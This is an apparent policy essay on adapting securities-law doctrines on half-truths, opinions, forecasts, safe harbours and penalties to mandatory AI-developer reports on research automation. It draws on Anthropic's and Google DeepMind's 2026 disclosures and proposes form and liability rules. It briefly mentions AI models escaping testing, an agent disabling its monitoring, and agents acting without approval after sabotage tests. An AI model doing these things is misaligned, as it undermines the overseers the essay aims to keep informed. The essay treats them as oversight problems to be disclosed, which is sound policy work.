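A developer could file every report on time, with every number correct, and still mislead officials. It might compare this quarter with an unusually weak one, or say it stayed below a limit without mentioning how close it came. Securities law prohibits half-truths, but the rule covers less than a designer of automation reports might expect.

### Silence, opinions and vague optimism

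Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored liquids, including heavy, high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a strict limit on sulphur in shipping fuel, to apply from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for that oil was shrinking, and its shares fell by about 41 per cent. An investor, Moab Partners, sued, arguing that Item 303 had required Macquarie to disclose the problem as a known trend.

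In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court held that breaking Item 303 was not enough to support the investor's claim. Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure omissions, where the missing information doesn't make anything the company said misleading. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to telling them that he had dessert. The SEC can still act against a company for breaking Item 303, and buyers in a public offering can sue under section 11 of the 1933 Act if the registration statement omits a material fact that the rules required.

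Silence is therefore lawful unless a specific rule requires disclosure, and that rule needs its own penalty. The penalties in the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation cover knowingly false statements and missing records. A statute should add a penalty for leaving out a listed item, whether or not the omission misled anyone. Otherwise a developer might be safer omitting an unfavorable figure than disclosing it with a poor explanation. Without a list of required items, a half-truth rule also exposes developers to more legal risk the more they publish.

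An opinion can mislead investors even when it is sincere. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors in 2005 that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued the company, alleging that payments it received from drug makers were kickbacks. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis for the opinion that conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume. For example, a company might say that it believes its conduct is lawful without having asked a lawyer, or while knowing that the government disagrees. But a company doesn't have to mention every fact that weighs against its opinion. Readers know that opinions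 involve weighing evidence, and courts expect them to notice hedges elsewhere in the document. *Omnicare* was a section 11 case, and lower courts have since applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

Courts also reject claims over vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit against a health insurer that had made general statements about its integrity and its efforts to follow Medicare rules, although regulators had found serious failures to follow them.

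The table applies these doctrines to the earlier example of 1,000 code changes, in which AI wrote 920 and nobody read 330 of those.

| What the developer says about human review | Likely treatment in securities law | What a mandatory item should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pure omission, lawful unless a rule requires the figure | The number of unread changes, or a statement that the developer has not measured it or is withholding it |
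| "Our engineers review AI-written code" | Possible half-truth | The number of AI-written changes and how many of them a person read |
| "We believe our review is effective", after an internal test in which reviewers missed most planted faults | Possibly a misleading opinion | The basis for the opinion and the strongest known evidence against it |
| "We are deeply committed to human oversight" | Puffery | Nothing, since the form should not invite such sentences |

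### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how hard it is to apply the half-truth standard to research automation. Anthropic's safety policy includes a warning threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that doubling means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. The threshold also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase and that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity.

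In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also prepared a private version, which METR, the independent evaluator, could read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

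METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, the report's cut-off date, was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

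The public statement was literally true if the right figure was 1.97. It would also have been true at 1.2, and a reader could not tell which was closer. Many readers would probably have taken it to mean that Anthropic was comfortably below the threshold. Under *Omnicare*, an omission matters when the omitted fact conflicts with what a reader would take from the statement. Here the company omitted its own view that it might have passed 2, so the statement was arguably a half-truth.

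There is also a good case that the statement was not misleading. A court would read it alongside the rest of the report, where Anthropic had disclosed that it was less confident than before. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company explained that its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer captured improvements in its models. The private version also contained a reason to think the true figure was lower than the central estimate. A company that weighs mixed evidence and concludes "probably below 2" has not misled anyone merely by omitting the evidence for a figure above 2.

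The difference between 1.6 and 1.97 might not be material to an investor deciding what to pay for a share, but a safety official deciding whether to prepare for a crossed threshold would want to know it. It is also unclear whether a voluntary safety report, written before Anthropic sold shares to the public, was a statement made in connection with buying or selling securities. No court has ruled on either question, and the facts could support either side.

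Anthropic's defence is partly about confidentiality. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, responded to METR's work by saying that many of its conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a better argument for withholding the evidence than for the wording of the conclusion. A rival might learn something from the indicator behind the 1.97, but it is hard to see how it would gain much from reading "close to 2" instead of "less than 2".

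Anthropic also did more than the law required. It published a long report that included unflattering incidents, and gave METR the access that revealed the difference in wording. A developer that had published nothing would not have faced that criticism. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, an often critical review, credits the company with revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have withheld. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company also had one of its own models check whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what staff knew. The check took 24 minutes, and the model's output began with a disclosure of its own conflict of interest.

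In its May review of Anthropic's earlier February report, METR (2026) found a plainer error: a summary of a staff survey had counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because it had other evidence. It thought the survey provided little information, partly because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. Even one miscounted answer can matter in a small survey, so a filing should give the number of people asked, the number who answered each question and the number who gave each answer.

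### From a possible risk to a met threshold

As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, its prospectus of 26 October warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, while the prospectus was still in draft, the company added that this had already happened. The difference can matter legally. In a 2021 case about a security flaw in the Google+ social network, a federal appeals court allowed investors to argue that Alphabet had misled them by presenting a risk as merely possible after it had already occurred.

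The same amendment included a warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). On 10 November the company disclosed that it had determined it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Yet in a technical document dated the day before, it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the document concerns a single model and the disclosure concerns the direction of the company's research. He found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

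*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR had already concluded from METR's wider assessment that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. Within three months, a reader could have found "not yet", "plausibly", "imminently" and "met" given as answers to much the same question. The answers differed partly because of new evidence and partly because people were assessing different things. A filing that specified the date, the models covered and whether the answer relied on a forecast would have let readers separate these causes.

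### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's public statements were also hard to reconcile. In October, the company reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly and that its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International reported the remarks in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

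Both accounts can be true. Suppose the company's index used to rise by 10 points a year, but gains have become harder to find and it would now rise by only 7 without AI's help. If AI adds the other 3, it accounts for nearly a third of the gain, yet the pace has not changed. The two statements may also cover different periods, since the interview appeared more than a month later. Or Kavukcuoglu may have been thinking mainly of how often the company releases models, which can increase while the best model improves no faster than before.

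An investor who read only the interview and an official who read only the October account would still form opposite impressions. Requiring a developer that credits AI with a gain to state what the gain is measured against would fix this. "Faster than last year" and "faster than we would have been without AI" are separate claims, and a filing should have a line for each.

### Comparison periods, tone and dropped figures

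Accounting researchers have found that companies often present accurate results selectively. *Strategic Benchmarks in Earnings Announcements* (Schrand and Walther, 2000) found that when managers compared their latest profit with an earlier period's, they were more likely to mention a one-off gain from selling property in that earlier period than a one-off loss. Suppose a company's profit fell from $12 million last year to $11 million this year. If $2 million of last year's profit came from selling a building, managers can point this out and report a rise from $10 million to $11 million. If last year's profit was instead reduced by a $2 million loss on a building, the fair comparison is with $14 million, and managers have a reason not to mention the loss. Schrand and Walther also found signs that investors adopted whichever comparison the company gave them.

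Developers have even more freedom when reporting research automation, because they choose the baseline as well as what to mention about it. Anthropic, for instance, gave two different baselines for its eightfold rise in code per engineer in the same article. But it also candidly told readers there that the figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

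The choice of words can mislead too. Huang, Teoh and Zhang (2014), in *Tone Management*, counted positive and negative words in more than 14,000 earnings press releases and estimated how positive each should have been given the company's results and circumstances. A 500-word release with 15 positive words and 5 negative ones has a net tone of 2 per cent. If similar companies average 1 per cent, the extra percentage point counts as abnormal. Unusually positive releases tended to come before lower earnings and cash flow. Share prices rose when these releases came out and then slipped over the next two quarters, so investors seem to have believed them at first. The managers may have sincerely been too optimistic, but their tone would still have misled readers who relied on it.

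*Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence* (Li, 2008) applied the Fog index to more than 50,000 annual reports. The index adds the average number of words per sentence to the percentage of words with three or more syllables, then multiplies the total by 0.4. A text with 25-word sentences and 20 per cent long words scores 18, which is conventionally considered unreadable. The average report scored above 19. Companies with lower earnings had longer reports that were harder to read.

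This is weaker evidence of concealment than the research on comparison periods, because bad results may simply take more explaining. Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, also object that the index treats ordinary business words such as "company" and "operations" as difficult. Scoring automation reports for readability would probably tell a regulator little, and developers could improve their scores by shortening sentences. The regulator would do better to require that important facts appear where the writing cannot obscure them.

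Companies can also stop publishing a figure. In February 2019 Twitter reported 321 million monthly users, 9 million fewer than a year earlier, and announced that it would soon drop the measure. It would instead report daily users who could see advertisements, a group that had grown 9 per cent to 126 million. Twitter had a respectable reason, since these users were closer to what advertisers paid for, but the switch also replaced a falling number with a rising one. *Is Silence Golden?* (Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal, 2011) found a similar pattern among companies that stopped publishing quarterly earnings forecasts. These companies had performed worse beforehand than those that continued, and their share prices fell when they announced the decision.

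A developer can reasonably drop a test once its models score near the maximum, as Anthropic's had begun to do on some tests, because the score stops showing improvement. But a developer could also call a test "saturated" to avoid reporting an unfavorable result. This is a particular concern for tests of oversight, where a score near the maximum is good news and any later fall is important.

### Enforcement over exaggerated AI claims

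The closest enforcement precedent is the SEC's January 2025 order against Presto Automation, which sold restaurants an AI voice system, Presto Voice, that took drive-through orders. The SEC found that Presto had misled investors by claiming that the product eliminated the need for human order-taking, although the vast majority of orders taken by Presto's own version of the system needed human intervention. Presto had also failed to disclose that its deployed systems ran for a time on another company's technology. The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the law but imposed no fine.

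Presto's claim closely resembles a statement about research automation because both depend on how much unseen work people do. The SEC relied on a provision that a company can violate through carelessness, without intending to deceive. That matters for automation metrics because an executive may repeat an impressive percentage without knowing how staff calculated it. The SEC also faulted Presto's procedures for checking its disclosures. A regulator could ask a developer to keep a short record of who approved each automation figure and what evidence they saw.

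Similarly, in March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In April 2025 the SEC and the Justice Department charged the founder of Nate, a private company, who had raised more than $42 million for a shopping app that supposedly completed purchases automatically. Prosecutors alleged that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors, many of them in the Philippines, had completed the purchases by hand. The Nate case shows that such charges aren't limited to listed companies.

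All four companies were accused of claiming more AI than they had. A developer that wants to avoid extra safeguards has the opposite motive and may describe heavily automated research as a collaboration between people and AI. These cases offer little guidance on such understatement, which is also less likely to cost investors money. An automation statute should therefore prohibit misleading statements in either direction, without requiring proof that anyone lost money.

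### Rules for drafting the form

The form should begin with a table that has the same rows in the same order for every developer. Commentary with a word limit would follow, and could explain the figures but not replace them. An entry for the pace of progress might look like this for an imaginary developer whose safety policy sets a threshold of 2.

| Pace of progress compared with the fixed baseline | This quarter | Previous quarter | Same quarter last year |
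|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 1.9 times | 1.6 times | 1.1 times |
| Range the developer considers 80 per cent likely | 1.5 to 2.4 | 1.3 to 2.0 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| Estimated chance that the true figure is 2 or more | 40% | 10% | Under 1% |
| Tests used that are close to their maximum score | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 | None |

This developer could still truthfully write that progress had not doubled, but an official would see at once that it might have. The ranges would be partly guesswork, and a developer could make them so wide that they were useless. Asking for the probability that progress has passed the threshold makes that harder, because the developer must give a number that officials can compare with later evidence. If the developer's experts disagree substantially, it should also report the spread of their estimates.

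The regulator, not the developer, should choose the comparison periods. The previous quarter shows recent change, and the same quarter a year earlier gives a longer view. All columns should use the current method. If the method has changed, a note should give the figures as originally filed. The developer could add another comparison in the commentary if it explained why the required ones were misleading, for instance because a huge training run had distorted one quarter.

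Public statements need a rule too, since a developer might file a careful table in confidence and then give journalists a more reassuring summary. The statute could include a clause such as this:

> A developer that publicly states it has not reached a threshold must also publish its best estimate. If it withholds the estimate as confidential, it must state whether the estimate is within 10 per cent of the threshold and whether, in its own assessment, it could plausibly have reached the threshold.

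Under this clause, a developer with an estimate of 1.97 and a threshold of 2 would have to disclose that its estimate was within 10 per cent of the threshold. It could still keep the underlying tests and training data secret. The clause would give developers some reason to avoid discussing thresholds publicly, so it would work best alongside a duty to publish at least a brief conclusion on each threshold.

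A developer that wants to drop an item should have to give its reason, the last value and the name of the executive who approved the change. It should then report the old figure and its replacement side by side for four quarters, so that officials can see whether the two support different conclusions. The regulator could waive this overlap if continuing the old measure would be expensive or pointless. For a saturated test, the developer could leave the final score in the table, mark it as saturated and add a harder test below it. Oversight measures should stay even when the scores are nearly perfect, because rerunning them is the only way to notice a decline.

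## Setting liability for forecasts and false statements

Even a developer that fills in the form honestly will get some entries wrong, especially forecasts. If developers were penalized for every missed forecast, they would forecast as vaguely as they could, but if they were never penalized, they could file whatever suited them. Congress faced this problem with listed companies, which complained that lawyers sued them whenever they missed a forecast and their shares fell, whether or not anyone had lied. In 1995 it passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act over President Clinton's veto, giving forecasts special protection.

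### How the 1995 safe harbour works

The Act created a safe harbour, a rule that under stated conditions protects speakers from liability for forward-looking statements. The U.S. Code defines these statements to include projections of revenue and other financial items, management's plans and objectives for future operations, statements about future economic performance, and the assumptions behind any of these.

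Suppose a listed developer says in January that it expects AI to lead half of its research by June, but by June AI leads only 20 per cent. The developer's stock falls and an investor sues. The January statement probably meets the definition of a forward-looking statement because it gives an objective for future operations. A prediction about the general pace of AI progress would fit the definition less well, though the SEC can add to the kinds of statement it covers. The investor loses if the developer identified the January statement as a forecast and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the result differ.

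If the warnings were inadequate, the investor has to prove that an executive officer made or approved the statement with actual knowledge that it was false or misleading. Proving recklessness is not enough, nor is proving that a researcher knew 50 per cent was impossible if no executive did.

Because the statute joins these two protections with "or", most courts hold that adequate warnings protect even a forecast that the speaker knew to be false. This result is strange for investors and would be worse for a safety regulator, which asks mainly to learn what the developer really expects.

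Much therefore depends on what counts as a meaningful warning. In 2001 American Express predicted that its losses on high-yield bonds would fall for the rest of the year, and about two months later it announced an $826 million charge. In 2010 a federal appeals court found the company's warnings close to boilerplate and noted that they had not changed as the problem grew. The company won anyway, because the investors had not shown that its executives knew the prediction was false.

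The medical supplier Baxter lost a similar argument in 2004, when another appeals court refused to dismiss *Asher v. Baxter* before investors could see internal documents. The court reasoned that these might show Baxter had left out the main risks it knew about. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, some commentators feared that companies would stop forecasting to avoid such expensive document searches, but this had not happened by 2007.

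### Forecasts outside the safe harbour

The safe harbour applies only to companies that already file reports with the SEC, and only in private lawsuits. The SEC can still bring a case over a protected forecast. The statute also excludes forecasts in these situations:

- the company has a recent conviction for certain crimes, or in the past three years has come under a government order over securities fraud;
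- the forecast is part of financial statements prepared under accounting rules;
- the company makes it in connection with an initial public offering, a tender offer, a buyout that takes the company private, or a "rollup" that combines several partnerships;
- the company issues penny stock, or is a shell raising money for a business it has yet to choose;
- it concerns an offering by a partnership or limited liability company, or the operations of one;
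- it appears in an investment company's registration statement or in an investor's report of a large shareholding.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, fell outside the protection both because it concerned an initial public offering and because Anthropic was not yet a reporting company. The parallel safe harbour for the 1933 Act, also in the U.S. Code, excludes initial offerings too. Anthropic therefore had to rely on weaker defences. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) describes the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which judges developed and which is also available to private companies. It generally requires sufficient warnings and no intent to deceive. Rule 175, which the SEC adopted in 1979, also protects a forecast in a registration statement unless the investor shows that the company lacked a reasonable basis for it or did not act in good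 faith.

Companies seldom trust these defences enough to publish forecasts when they first sell shares. Amanda Rose, a law professor, argued in a letter to the SEC that the exclusion prevents nearly all public projections by management in initial offerings, and that this leaves reasonable investors worse off.

Anthropic still said a lot about the future, much of it in warnings and plans. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors, more than four times Meta's 15,600. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and noted that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. In November, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet its own acceleration threshold, which Rijo reports was based on internal estimates and expectations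 for future models. A safety official would read that sentence as a warning, but an investor could also read it as a promise of faster progress, and it gave no date or probability that anyone could later check.

Arguably, the most informative statement about the future in the amended filing was that Anthropic had already signed leases and purchase commitments worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. A company can revise a forecast at no cost, but getting out of contracts is expensive. An automation report could include the compute a developer has already contracted for, next to its forecast of how much its agents will use.

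A legal duty to file forecasts would need its own safe harbour, because the 1995 Act's safe harbour would not cover a developer that stays private. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation protects truthful disclosures but has no rule for forecasts, which are neither true nor false when filed. Rule 175 is a better model than the 1995 Act. It would protect a developer that believed its forecast and had a reasonable basis for it, even if the forecast proved wrong. Adding warnings would not protect a developer that did not believe its own forecast.

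### Present facts inside forecasts and warnings

Companies often put a claim about the present and a claim about the future in the same sentence. Quality Systems, which sold software to doctors, told investors that its pipeline of possible sales was growing and forecast higher profits. Investors alleged that the pipeline was shrinking. In 2017 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that the safe harbour does not protect the part of a mixed statement that describes the present. The profit forecasts also lost their protection, because a warning that left investors with a false picture of current sales could not be meaningful.

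It can be hard to separate a statement about the present from a forecast. In 2017 Tesla said that its preparations were on track for making 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, but it fell far short. Investors argued that "on track" described the state of the factory at the time. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in 2021, reasoning that announcing a goal already implies that current conditions allow it, so saying "on track" without more detail only repeats the goal. The safe harbour for forecasts therefore applied.

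Developers make similar statements. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that the company might totally fail. By the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, a later claim to be "on track" would give investors almost nothing that a court could test. An automation report should instead list the milestones the developer set for the goal and identify those it has met.

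A company can also hide a present fact behind a risk warning, as in the Google+ case. In March 2018, Google found a flaw in Google+ that had exposed users' private data. According to the investors' complaint, an internal memo warned executives that disclosure would bring immediate attention from regulators. Google's parent, Alphabet, did not mention the flaw in its next two quarterly reports and stated in them that its risk factors had not materially changed. Those risk factors included warnings that a privacy or security failure could harm the company. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw in October. The Ninth Circuit let the investors' claims proceed over warnings that presented a past event as a mere possibility, even though Google had fixed the flaw before Alphabet filed the reports. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

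The court went further in a 2023 case against Facebook. In early 2017 the company had warned that improper access to users' data could damage its business. It already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of users. A trial judge thought the warning was accurate because this had not yet hurt Facebook. Two of the three appeals judges disagreed, because the warning presented the improper access itself as hypothetical. The Supreme Court heard argument in November 2024 but then dismissed the case without deciding it.

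Companies object that this rule requires a history of past mishaps in every warning, and that nobody reads a list of risks as a statement about the past. The Sixth Circuit took roughly that view in a 2015 case about food safety at KFC's restaurants in China. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so their lawyers are likely to plan around the stricter rule. Anthropic's prospectus reported some risks as past events. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the prospectus disclosed that models had escaped testing.

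For automation reports, the regulator can mostly avoid the dispute by designing the form so that developers must state, next to each risk, whether the event has ever happened, how many times, and when it last did. A developer whose agent disabled its monitoring in May could not write in July only that agents "could" do so.

### How lawsuits affect forecasts

*The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) followed 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies before and after the 1995 Act. Afterwards, more of them published forecasts of sales or profits, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger among companies at greater risk of lawsuits, which suggests that fear of being sued had been holding them back. The study did not find that forecasts became less accurate,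 though critics had expected careless ones. A boom in technology shares in the same years may explain some of the increase, since companies had good news to predict.

*Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) examined companies sued in 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005. After the lawsuits, the companies gave investors less information, even though the safe harbour was available to them. The lawsuits may not be the whole explanation, because a company that has just been sued has usually also suffered a shock that makes its future harder to predict.

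*Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) avoided that problem by using changes in state law. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf. Companies in those states then published more earnings forecasts and wrote longer discussions of their results.

Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*. They studied legal changes that altered the risk of lawsuits for some companies, and used other companies as a comparison group. Companies issued more forecasts when their risk rose and fewer when it fell.

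These results may differ because legal risk affects forecasts of good and bad news differently. Investors can sue over an optimistic forecast that proves wrong, whereas an early warning of bad news reduces the damages. Suppose a company knows that its shares are worth $8 but they trade at $10, and investors buy a million shares a week. Investors will have overpaid by $4 million if the company warns them after two weeks, and by $20 million if it waits ten. Greater legal risk could therefore produce fewer optimistic forecasts and more early warnings, and the total number of forecasts could rise or fall. The studies also cover different kinds of lawsuit, so they don't directly contradict each other.

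A confidential automation report would not give developers the same incentive to warn early, because nobody trades on it and damages don't grow with each week of delay. The regulator could recreate that incentive with a fine that increases for each day a developer waits to report a problem after discovering it.

All four studies concern disclosures that companies chose to make, but a statute could require a forecast. Vague forecasts would then be a greater danger than silence. Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, studied companies' risk warnings. While these were voluntary, companies at high risk of lawsuits listed more risks, revised the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably than other companies. After the SEC required risk factors in annual reports from late 2005, the low-risk companies improved and the gap narrowed. The high-risk companies' warnings had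 also been more informative about how risky those companies actually were, but they lost that advantage after the change.

Making risk warnings longer and more standardised may even help companies legally. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, found that judges and SEC staff were less likely to criticise such warnings. A safe harbour that rewards warnings would probably lead AI developers to file a great many of them. Requiring a number, a range and a date for each forecast would leave less room for padding.

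### Reputation and the size of fines

Fines may not need to be large if companies caught lying lose enough money in other ways. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, tracked 585 companies that the SEC pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per company, but share values fell by much more. For every dollar of inflated value, a company lost that dollar and about $3.08 more when the truth came out. The researchers attributed 36 cents of the extra loss to expected legal penalties and the other $2.71 or so to lost reputation, more than seven times as much.

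That last figure is what remained after they subtracted the other losses, so it includes any mistakes in estimating those losses. The SEC had also chosen to pursue these companies, so they were probably the worst cases.

A developer without listed shares could in principle suffer the same loss. Share prices only measured the damage, which came from customers who bought less and from lenders and suppliers who demanded better terms. A private developer also has customers and investors, but they can react to a false report only if they learn about it, and they would not if both the filing and the penalty stayed confidential. The regulator should therefore publish its findings against a developer even when it keeps the underlying figures secret.

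Customers would also have to care about the misconduct for it to damage a developer's reputation. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies caught breaking environmental rules lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, with no sign of a further reputational loss. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) found that British financial firms suffered a reputational loss of nearly nine times the fine when their misconduct hurt customers or investors, but none when it hurt third parties.

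A developer that hides weak oversight mainly endangers third parties. Some business customers might still leave, particularly if they chose the developer for its reputation for safety, but others might be pleased to learn that its research was going faster than it had admitted. Deterrence would then depend mostly on legal penalties. If a developer gains $200 million by hiding a figure that would have delayed a model, and the regulator has a one in four chance of finding out, a fine of less than $800 million would leave the developer better off on average. California's SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue was $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026, by Rijo's account of the amended filing, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of sales.

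### Enforcement, fault and corrections

Private lawsuits work in securities law because investors read a company's statements, trade on them and can measure what they lose. Only the agency would read most automation filings, and the people at risk from poor oversight could rarely prove a loss in advance. It makes more sense for the regulator alone to enforce the rules, as long as it has the staff and the will to bring cases. SB 53 already lets only the state's attorney general seek penalties. The usual argument for private suits is that agencies run short of money or grow close to the companies they supervise. That is a real danger with only a handful of developers, though whistleblower protections would help.

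Investors in a listed developer could still sue over its public statements, and a confidential forecast that contradicted one of them would be valuable evidence. The blueprint proposes that compliance create no immunity or safe harbour under state law. Developers' lawyers might therefore assume that any filing could end up in court, and make every forecast bland. A statute could bar private litigants from using the forecasts in confidential filings while leaving the facts available to them. Some investors would lose evidence of real deception, but the regulator would probably get more candid forecasts.

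Federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully lie to an agency about something material, so the blueprint's penalty for knowing falsehoods adds less than it seems to. The penalty may also be narrow, because the U.S. Code's rules on how defendants share damages in securities cases define a knowing violation to exclude reckless conduct. If courts read an automation statute the same way, it would not cover carelessness, unlike the provision the SEC used against Presto Automation.

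Negligence is a better standard for facts a developer can take from its own logs. Negligence would be too harsh for forecasts, where hindsight makes honest mistakes look careless. SB 53 takes a sensible middle position. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

The regulator can also track how often a developer's forecasts prove accurate. If a developer gives a range each quarter that it considers 80 per cent likely to contain the result, about ten of every twelve results should fall inside. If the ranges were that reliable and the quarters were independent, five or fewer of twelve results would fall inside only about four times in a thousand. The quarters would not be entirely independent, because one misjudged trend can spoil several forecasts in a row. The regulator should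 respond to a poor record by questioning the developer about its method rather than fining it.

Someone senior at the AI developer should sign its report. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each periodic report. They must state that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the procedures used to produce it. Wilfully certifying a false report can bring up to 20 years in prison, but convictions have been hard to get. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial under the law.

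Evidence on whether signatures make reports more credible is mixed. In the summer of 2002 the SEC ordered the heads of several hundred of the largest companies to swear to their recent accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that investors hardly reacted. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) looked only at banks and found that their shares rose. Hirtle's explanation was that outsiders find banks unusually hard to understand, so they learned more from a signature. AI developers are at least as opaque as banks. Under the blueprint, each developer would name an officer responsible for its safety framework. That officer and the head of research could certify the automation report together, since they would know much more than a finance chief about whether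 anyone reads the agents' code.

Developers also need a reason to admit mistakes. The blueprint's protection for good-faith corrections provides one, but without limits it could reward filing a flattering figure and quietly fixing it months later. The protection could depend on the developer correcting the error within ten business days of discovering it, explaining the cause and restating every earlier quarter affected. It should not apply if the regulator had already started asking about the figure. Honest mistakes should sometimes make a developer look better and sometimes worse, so if six corrections in a row made it look worse than it had first reported, the regulator would have good grounds for an examination.

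### Four sentences from an invented report

The sentences below could appear in a developer's quarterly filing. The last column gives a reasonable rule for each, combining the standards above with *Omnicare*'s treatment of opinions.

| Sentence | Kind | When the developer is liable |
|---|---|---|
| "Agents used 24 per cent of our research compute this quarter." | Fact | The figure is materially wrong through carelessness, with a much larger penalty if someone responsible knew |
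| "We believe our reviewers catch most serious faults in AI-written code." | Opinion | The developer doesn't believe it, or leaves out facts about its basis that would change how an official reads it |
| "We expect agents to lead half of our research by next June." | Forecast | The developer didn't expect this, or had no reasonable basis on record |
| "Our agents passed every sabotage test, so next year they will start small training runs without approval." | Mixed | The rule for facts covers the test results, and the rule for forecasts covers the rest |

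Suppose the developer misreported its compute figure because an engineer had left out an overseas cluster, and the true figure was 31 per cent. If the developer found the error itself and corrected it within ten days, it would pay nothing. If it ignored an automatic alert about the missing cluster for two quarters, it would pay for negligence. If the head of research had known about the error and signed anyway, he or she would be personally liable too.

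The developer's opinion about the reviewers might be sincere, but an official would assume that somebody had tested them. If nobody had, the developer should have said so.

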